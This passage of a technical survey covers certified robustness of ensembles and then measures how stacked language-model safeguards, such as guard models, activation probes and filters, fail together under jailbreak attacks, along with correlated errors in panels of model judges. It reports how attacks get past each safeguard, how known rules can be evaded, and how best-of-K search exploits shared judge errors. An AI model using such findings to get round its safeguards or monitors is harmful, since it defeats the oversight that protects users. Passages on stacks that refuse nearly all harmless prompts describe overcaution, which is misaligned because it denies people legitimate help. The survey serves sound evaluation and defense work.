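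Classifying more noisy copies doesn't have the same effect, because it only makes the estimate of p_A more precise. In a model that Horváth and colleagues fitted to real networks, going from one member to 50 raised the expected radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many noisy copies with one network raised it by 28%.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, derived conditions based on gradients. For an equally weighted ensemble, let the lead be the true class's confidence minus a wrong class's confidence. The ensemble is robust within an L2 radius r if, for every wrong class,

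‖average gradient of the lead‖₂ ≤ (average lead)/r − βr

where β measures curvature, as in *TRS*. If the average gradient is longer than (average lead)/r + βr, the ensemble isn't robust. Between these two limits, the theorem gives no answer.

Suppose two members each have a lead of 0.5 and a gradient of length 1, with β = 0.2 and r = 0.6. The two limits are 0.713 and 0.953. If the gradients are orthogonal, their average has a length of 0.707, which is below the lower limit, so the ensemble is robust. If they are aligned, their average has a length of 1, which is above the upper limit, so an adversarial example exists.

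Yang and colleagues summarize this by calling diverse gradients and large margins necessary and sufficient. Strictly, the average gradient only has to be small relative to the margin, which members with similar gradients can also achieve if those gradients are small.

Ordinary networks have too much curvature for the theorem to be useful. Smoothing a network's confidence caps β at 2/σ², but the lead can't exceed 1, so the theorem then covers radii only up to 0.71σ. To compute certificates, Yang and colleagues instead combine the members and then apply the noise procedure to the combined classifier. They use the theorem to guide training. Their method, diversity-regularized training (DRT), rewards large leads and penalizes pairs of members whose gradients add up to a long vector.

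The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three L2 radii. The first six rows are from Yang and colleagues, and the last two are from *CEAR*, a 2026 defense. Each figure is the best result across the noise levels tested.

| System | Members | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 1 | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% |
| The same, averaged | 3 | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% |
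| The same, averaged, with DRT | 3 | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% |
| Adversarially trained on noisy images | 1 | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| The same, averaged | 3 | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% |
| The same, averaged, with DRT | 3 | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% |
| Single network in the CEAR tests | 1 | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| CEAR, best version at each radius | 5 | 51% | 25% | 15% |

The gain from plain averaging was as high as six points here, though Yang and colleagues call it negligible, usually under two. DRT helped most at large radii, but on ImageNet it reduced certified accuracy at small ones. With adversarially trained members, certified accuracy fell from 50.2% to 46.6% at a radius of 0.5 and rose from 28.2% to 30.4% at a radius of 2.0.

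Horváth and colleagues also found that ensembling helped less when the members were stronger. On CIFAR-10, averaging ten networks raised the average certified radius by 21% when the members were trained only on noisy images, but by 3% when they were also trained adversarially. Ensembles of three to five members achieved most of the improvement.

Equal weights may not be the best choice. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) sets the weights to maximize a certified lower bound on the margin, and notes that equal weights are not guaranteed to give an improvement when there are few members to choose from.

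### CEAR

CEAR trains its five members on a teacher's softened labels, with different amounts of noise. It has two rules for combining their outputs. One weights each member by its certified accuracy on separate validation images. The other uses the geometric median, the list of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the members' lists. One distorted list therefore has little influence on the result.

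The geometric median did best at small radii and the weighted vote at large ones. On MNIST at a radius of 1.5 with σ = 0.5, the weighted vote certified 58% of images, compared with 39% for a single network and 50% for an earlier weighted ensemble called SWEEN. At a radius of 0.3 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the corresponding figures were 26%, 13% and 18%. Varying the noise between members didn't always help. CEAR's best CIFAR-10 results at radii of 0.5 and 1.0 came from a version in which all members trained with the same amount of noise.

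These comparisons used weak baselines. At a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, CEAR's 15% is half of what Yang and colleagues reported in 2021 with three networks of the same architecture. One of CEAR's figures also looks wrong. CEAR reports that the weighted vote certifies 5% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.5, but at that noise level, the usual 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence can't certify a radius above 1.9.

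The attack tests were also limited, because the researchers built adversarial examples against only one member at a time and then measured how often they fooled the ensemble. At an L∞ budget of 0.03, 46% succeeded, compared with 60% for SWEEN. An attack on all five members together would probably do better. The certificates don't rule this out, because an L∞ perturbation of 0.03 can have an L2 length of 1.7, and CEAR certifies few CIFAR-10 images at that distance.

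### Decision trees

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches an answer. Verifying a single tree is easy, because a program can go through every wrong answer in the tree and compute the smallest change to the input that leads to it. For ensembles of trees, verification is NP-complete in general.

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why proving an ensemble safe is hard. A feature has a value of 11, and the attacker can change it by up to 2. One tree errs if the value drops to 10 or below, and another errs if it rises above 12. A third tree's threshold is 17, which the attacker can't reach. The attacker can fool either of the first two trees but not both at once, so the majority stays right. A verifier has to check for such conflicts between trees, and there can be very many.

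Calzavara and colleagues avoid this by training "large-spread" ensembles. If the attacker can change each feature by at most k, thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than 2k apart. A change to one feature can then affect only one tree, so attacks on different trees never conflict. To verify a majority vote of m trees, a program computes the smallest attack on each tree, sorts these attacks by size and combines the (m + 1)/2 smallest. For an L2 budget, their sizes combine as they do for orthogonal linear members. This takes O(N + m log m) time, where N is the total number of nodes.

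Verifying a large-spread forest of 101 trees on the whole test set of handwritten twos and sixes took 129 seconds, with an L∞ budget of 0.015. An existing verifier took 22,220 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and left 168 images undecided. The large-spread forest was also more robust (94% versus 62% to 72%) and equally accurate. On a malware dataset, however, accuracy on unaltered inputs fell from 98% to 88%.

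Large-spread ensembles lack the kind of protection in the example, where fooling one tree prevents the attacker from fooling another. For an L∞ budget, the combined attack is no larger than the largest individual attack it uses. The extra robustness must therefore come from trees that are individually harder to fool. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that the fast method also assumes each tree casts one vote, which excludes boosted ensembles that add up the trees' scores.

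### What certificates don't cover

Most certified radii are small, and each certificate applies to one norm. A smoothing certificate needs an L2 radius of 1.74 to cover every L∞ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The best ensemble in the table certifies only 24.1% of images at a radius of 1.75.

*Position* (2025) explains that the usual smoothing certificates cover only perturbations added to the input. Rotating an image or shifting it by one pixel can easily change it by more than the certified L2 radius, though a person would hardly notice. Horváth and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't yet extend to realistic perturbations, and warn that someone could use such certificates to persuade regulators that a system is safe in general.

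A certificate also shows only that the answer won't change, not that it is correct. With smoothing, a given certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being invalid because of unlucky sampling.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. Certifying one image with ten members and 100,000 noisy copies takes a million network evaluations. Horváth and colleagues reduced this by starting with 100 copies and adding more only if the result was unclear, and by skipping the other members when the first five agreed. For a radius chosen in advance, certification was up to 67 times faster. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes computing full certificates less often and relying on a statistical guarantee for the rest, which means that not every input gets its own proof.

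## Do stacked safeguards around language models fail together?

Companies often put several safeguards around a language model to stop people from getting harmful answers. A filter may screen the prompt, a guard model may classify the prompt and the response, and a probe may check the model's internal activations for signs of a harmful request. If any one of them can block a request, the stack is a veto ensemble, and the attacker needs a single prompt that gets past every member and still produces a harmful answer. Systemic Adversarial Robustness, by contrast, counts the inputs an attacker needs when models work separately. An attacker can reword a request completely, so tests of these stacks have no perturbation budget. Researchers count how many requests on a fixed list an attack gets the model to answer.

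### How correlation raises joint failure

Suppose two members miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful inputs, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate at which both safeguards would miss if their misses were independent. The second is the covariance of the two misses, which equals their correlation times the product of their standard deviations. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

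If two safeguards each miss 20% of attacks, both miss 4% when their misses are independent. At a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%. The second safeguard then catches 32% of what the first one misses, instead of 80%. Correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the safeguards are more accurate. If each missed only 1%, both would miss 0.01% if their misses were independent, but about 0.6% at the same correlation, which is about 60 times as much.

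The rate at which two ensemble members both miss an input can't exceed the lower of their individual miss rates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of members that miss 10% and 5% of inputs. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.5% of inputs, and the most they could both miss is 5%. At that maximum, the correlation is only 0.69, even though the member with the 10% miss rate catches none of the other's misses.

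With three or more members, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three members each miss half of all inputs. The first two fail independently, and the third misses an input exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Every pair is uncorrelated, yet all three fail together on 25% of inputs, twice the 12.5% expected if all three were independent.

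### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured shared failures in a stack of seven safeguards. They distinguish three quantities:

- **Same behaviors breached.** A behavior is one harmful request on the test list. The attacker adapts to each member separately, and the researchers compare which behaviors get past each one. The winning prompts usually differ between members.
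- **Same inputs missed.** Every member sees the same prompts, and the researchers compare which ones each member misses. The formula for joint failure applies to this quantity.
- **Success against the assembled stack.** The attacker adapts to all the members working together.

None of these quantities can substitute for another. Suppose an attacker beats each of two detectors on the same 80 of 100 behaviors, but each detector would have caught every prompt that beat the other. The detectors then have the same vulnerable behaviors but no missed prompts in common. An attack on the pair might still find new prompts that beat both, or such prompts might not exist. The last two quantities differed widely for Abdelnabi and Fritz's image classifiers, where attacks on one model rarely fooled another but a joint attack fooled all four.

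The order of the safeguards also matters. Some change the prompt or the way the model generates its answer, so later safeguards receive different inputs than they did when tested alone.

### Seven safeguards under two attacks

In the main tests, the safeguards protected Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023 that refuses relatively few requests. The researchers used 100 behaviors from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and ran each attack three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard. They set the filters and probes to block about 1% of a separate set of ordinary instructions.

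Two of the safeguards are filters that look for unusual text, one using the model's word probabilities and the other using surface statistics. Two are probes that read an early and a middle layer of the model. The others are an 8-billion-parameter guard model, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and an aggregator that runs the model on four slightly garbled copies of the prompt and takes a vote.

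The table shows how often two automated attacks succeeded, and how often each system failed to answer harmless prompts. The first set of harmless prompts has 100 that match the harmful prompts in topic. The second has 400 from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals.

| System | First attack succeeded | Second attack succeeded | Matched harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
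| No safeguards | 74% | 22% | 8% | 16% |
| Word-probability filter | 72% | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| Surface-statistics filter | 74% | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% | 17% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% | 25% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% | 86% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% | 35% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | Not reported | 82% | Not tested |
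| All seven | 2% | Not reported | 83% | 99.5% |

The guard model provided almost all of the protection against the first attack. The second attack tried about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts per behavior, yet it got past the guard model on 19% of attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard still stopped 81% of these attempts, but 78% failed even with no safeguards. An attacker who could use both methods would have gotten past the guard on 64 of 300 attempts, or 21%.

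The refusal prompt, by contrast, did nothing against the first attack but cut the success rate of the second from 22% to 7%. A developer who tested only the first attack would have kept the guard and dropped the refusal prompt, while one who tested only the second might have done the reverse.

Grading adds some uncertainty to these figures. A language model graded each response as harmful or not, and its verdict changed 4.7% of the time when it graded the same response twice. It declined to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader counted 167 of these as successful attacks, so treating all 240 as failed attacks would have made the safeguards look better than they were. One of the researchers labeled 618 responses, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and counted 494 successful attacks where the graders had counted 402. Errors of this size can't explain the gap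 between 74% and 3%, but they could matter when comparing safeguards that differ by only a few points.

### Most shared failures also occur without safeguards

An attack that involves chance may succeed on a behavior in one run and fail in the next. To measure how much runs agree, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the first attack three times on the unprotected model. The runs succeeded on largely the same behaviors, with pairwise correlations of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56 (average 0.62).

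They then computed the same correlation for every pair of safeguards, each attacked separately. The 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Five were above 0.62, by at most 0.026, far less than the uncertainty in the estimates. The six pairs with the guard model were all at or below 0.11, mainly because that model blocked nearly everything, leaving little variation to correlate. The second attack gave a similar result. Runs on the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.30, and only one pair of safeguards was above that, by 0.03.

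The safeguards are therefore not independent, but no pair in the study clearly shares more failures than two attacks on the bare model do. Much of the agreement arises because some behaviors are easier to elicit than others. Suppose, for example, that two safeguards never fail on half of the behaviors and each fails 80% of the time on the other half, independently of one another. Each fails on 40% overall, and both fail on 32% instead of the 16% expected under independence. Their failures have a correlation of 0.67, even though the safeguards share no weakness except that some behaviors are easier to elicit.

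When the researchers controlled for each behavior's difficulty, measured by how often it succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A second statistical method attributed 83% of the correlation to difficulty. Correlated failures help an attacker whatever their cause, but the cause matters when a defender chooses new members, because a different kind of detector may not help much if the model itself readily answers certain requests.

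### On shared prompts, some safeguards did nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured missed inputs by testing every member on 800 prompts, which were the final prompts from one run of the first attack against each of the seven safeguards and the unprotected model. The correlations between members ranged from 0.016 to 1.

The failures of the word-probability filter and the early-layer probe were perfectly correlated because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Both always returned the model's own answer, so they failed exactly where the unprotected model failed. The surface-statistics filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard model 786. Without the unprotected model for comparison, the perfect correlation might have looked like evidence of a deep shared weakness.

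The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the 300 prompts from the first attack. The researchers had set its threshold to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but at that threshold it blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

### Why estimates from single members were too low

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately might estimate the stack's failure rate by counting the behaviors that got past every safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the failure rate when they attacked the assembled stack directly.

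| Stack | Estimate from separate tests | Attack on the assembled stack | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| All except the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Two filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Surface-statistics filter and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The estimate was too low for every stack in which the guard model didn't mask the difference. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-member stack improved on its best member by seven points, rather than the estimated 17.

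Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the members. Random variation between attack runs is a simpler explanation for much of it. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of behaviors, and their successes have a correlation of 0.62, so by the formula for joint failure, both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67%. Requiring success in both runs therefore lowers the success rate by seven points even without a safeguard, about as much as the gap for most of the pairs. Requiring success in six runs lowers it further.

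The pair of filters supports this explanation. Filters only block prompts, so any prompt that gets past both also gets past each one alone. With a perfect attack, the estimate from separate tests could not be lower than the stack's true failure rate. The estimate was lower here because the separate attacks missed some prompts that would have worked.

### The cost in false refusals

Interactions between members had a clearer effect on harmless prompts, which involve no search. When the seven members were tested separately, 60 of the 100 matched prompts drew a refusal from at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no member had refused alone. This is probably because the refusal prompt and the aggregator change how the model generates its answer, and together they cause refusals that neither causes alone.

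In a veto system, correlation between members reduces the number of harmless prompts refused, because the members' refusals overlap. The seven members' separate refusals covered 60 harmless prompts, but would have covered 81 if the members had refused independently. Assembling the members into a stack added more refusals of harmless prompts than this overlap saved.

Adding the other six members to the guard model raised refusals of matched harmless prompts from 26% to 83% but reduced the success of the first attack by less than one percentage point. The six members, particularly the refusal prompt, might have helped more against the second attack, but the study doesn't report testing the full stack against it.

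The researchers repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more often. No attack on the seven-member stack succeeded in 300 attempts, but the stack also refused all 500 harmless prompts. Even without safeguards, the model refused half of the matched harmless prompts, and the first attack succeeded only 15% of the time. Correlations between repeated attacks ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too wide a range to compare with the correlations between pairs of safeguards.

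The 15% also understated the risk. Prompts found while attacking the aggregator succeeded on 42% of behaviors against the unprotected model, so the direct attack had missed many prompts that worked. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 shared prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, and its failures still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model.

Both models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to current commercial systems. They also may not carry over to longer conversations, because the tests covered only single messages.

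### Panels of model judges

Developers also use language models as judges, for example to check facts or approve an AI agent's actions. Several 2026 studies measured how often such judges make the same mistakes, mostly in settings without an attacker.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested judges on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A judge paired with 174 fixed text-matching rules missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence, although the rules alone missed 13.4%. But the rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in an area they weren't written for, and Yang notes that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none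 of them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to classify the logical relationship between 1,000 pairs of sentences. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation ρ was 0.39. For k judges, Kohli computes the number of independent votes that would carry the same information as

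k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found no panel that clearly beat its best member on seven grading tasks.

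In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models to judge false claims made by changing a number or a name in a true one. The correlation between the judges' errors was similar for both kinds of claim, at 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. However, all three judges accepted the same false claim 3.1 times as often as they would if their errors were independent when a number was changed, and 18.1 times as often when a name was changed. This difference could arise because the judges' individual error rates differed between the two kinds of claim. If two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, they err together 2.6 times as often as independent judges would when each errs 20% of the time, and 8.6 times as often when each errs 5% of the time.

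A very small test suggests that stronger judges can miss the same harmful responses as a weaker one. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) examined ten harmful responses that one safety judge had confidently rated harmless. Two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same one and missed the other nine.

### Judges from different developers

Evidence is mixed on whether using judges from different developers reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. Kohli found a difference of only 0.05 between same-developer and other pairs, and Yang found no clear advantage for judges from different companies.

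Gorbett and colleagues show that a lower correlation may not help much. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims from five datasets, using probes to read each model's judgment from its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

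Accuracy had a larger effect. With the models' text answers, adjusted to accept as many claims as the probes did, both models accepted 13.3% of false claims. In the formula for joint failure, individual error rates contributed 9.3 points of this and correlation contributed 4.0. With probes, the total fell to 9.1%, with 5.4 points from individual error rates and 3.7 from correlation, so nearly all the improvement came from fewer individual errors.

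### Errors that disagreement can't reveal

A panel of judges can flag an answer when its members disagree, but not when they all make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part specific to that judge. Averaging over more judges shrinks only the individual part, and disagreement depends only on that part. If every judge scores a response two points too high, the scores are the same as if the response were two points better, so nobody can detect the error from the scores alone.

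Outside information can help judges avoid shared errors. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three judges a trusted reference for each claim, they found no case in which all three accepted a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues use a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They ask judges about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two judges accept both statements, they must share an error. After the same adjustment to the text answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. It misses shared errors when both judges accept the false statement and reject the true one.

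Shared errors matter more when someone searches for answers that the panel scores highly. Afrin and Shihab proved a bound for systems that pick the best-scoring of K candidates. On average, the panel's score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most a fixed offset plus √(2v · ln K), where v limits the spread of the averaged error. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the second term by 73%. The proof assumes that very large errors are rare, even among candidates chosen in response to earlier scores. An adaptive attacker looks for those errors, so the bound may not hold against one.

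Training a model on a panel's verdicts can also pass the panel's errors to the model. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using other models' verdicts as the reward. The training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the models answered correctly. A majority vote of five strict judges rejected ten or eleven of those answers. After training, the two models refused to answer 85% and 95% of new questions of this kind that they had previously answered correctly.
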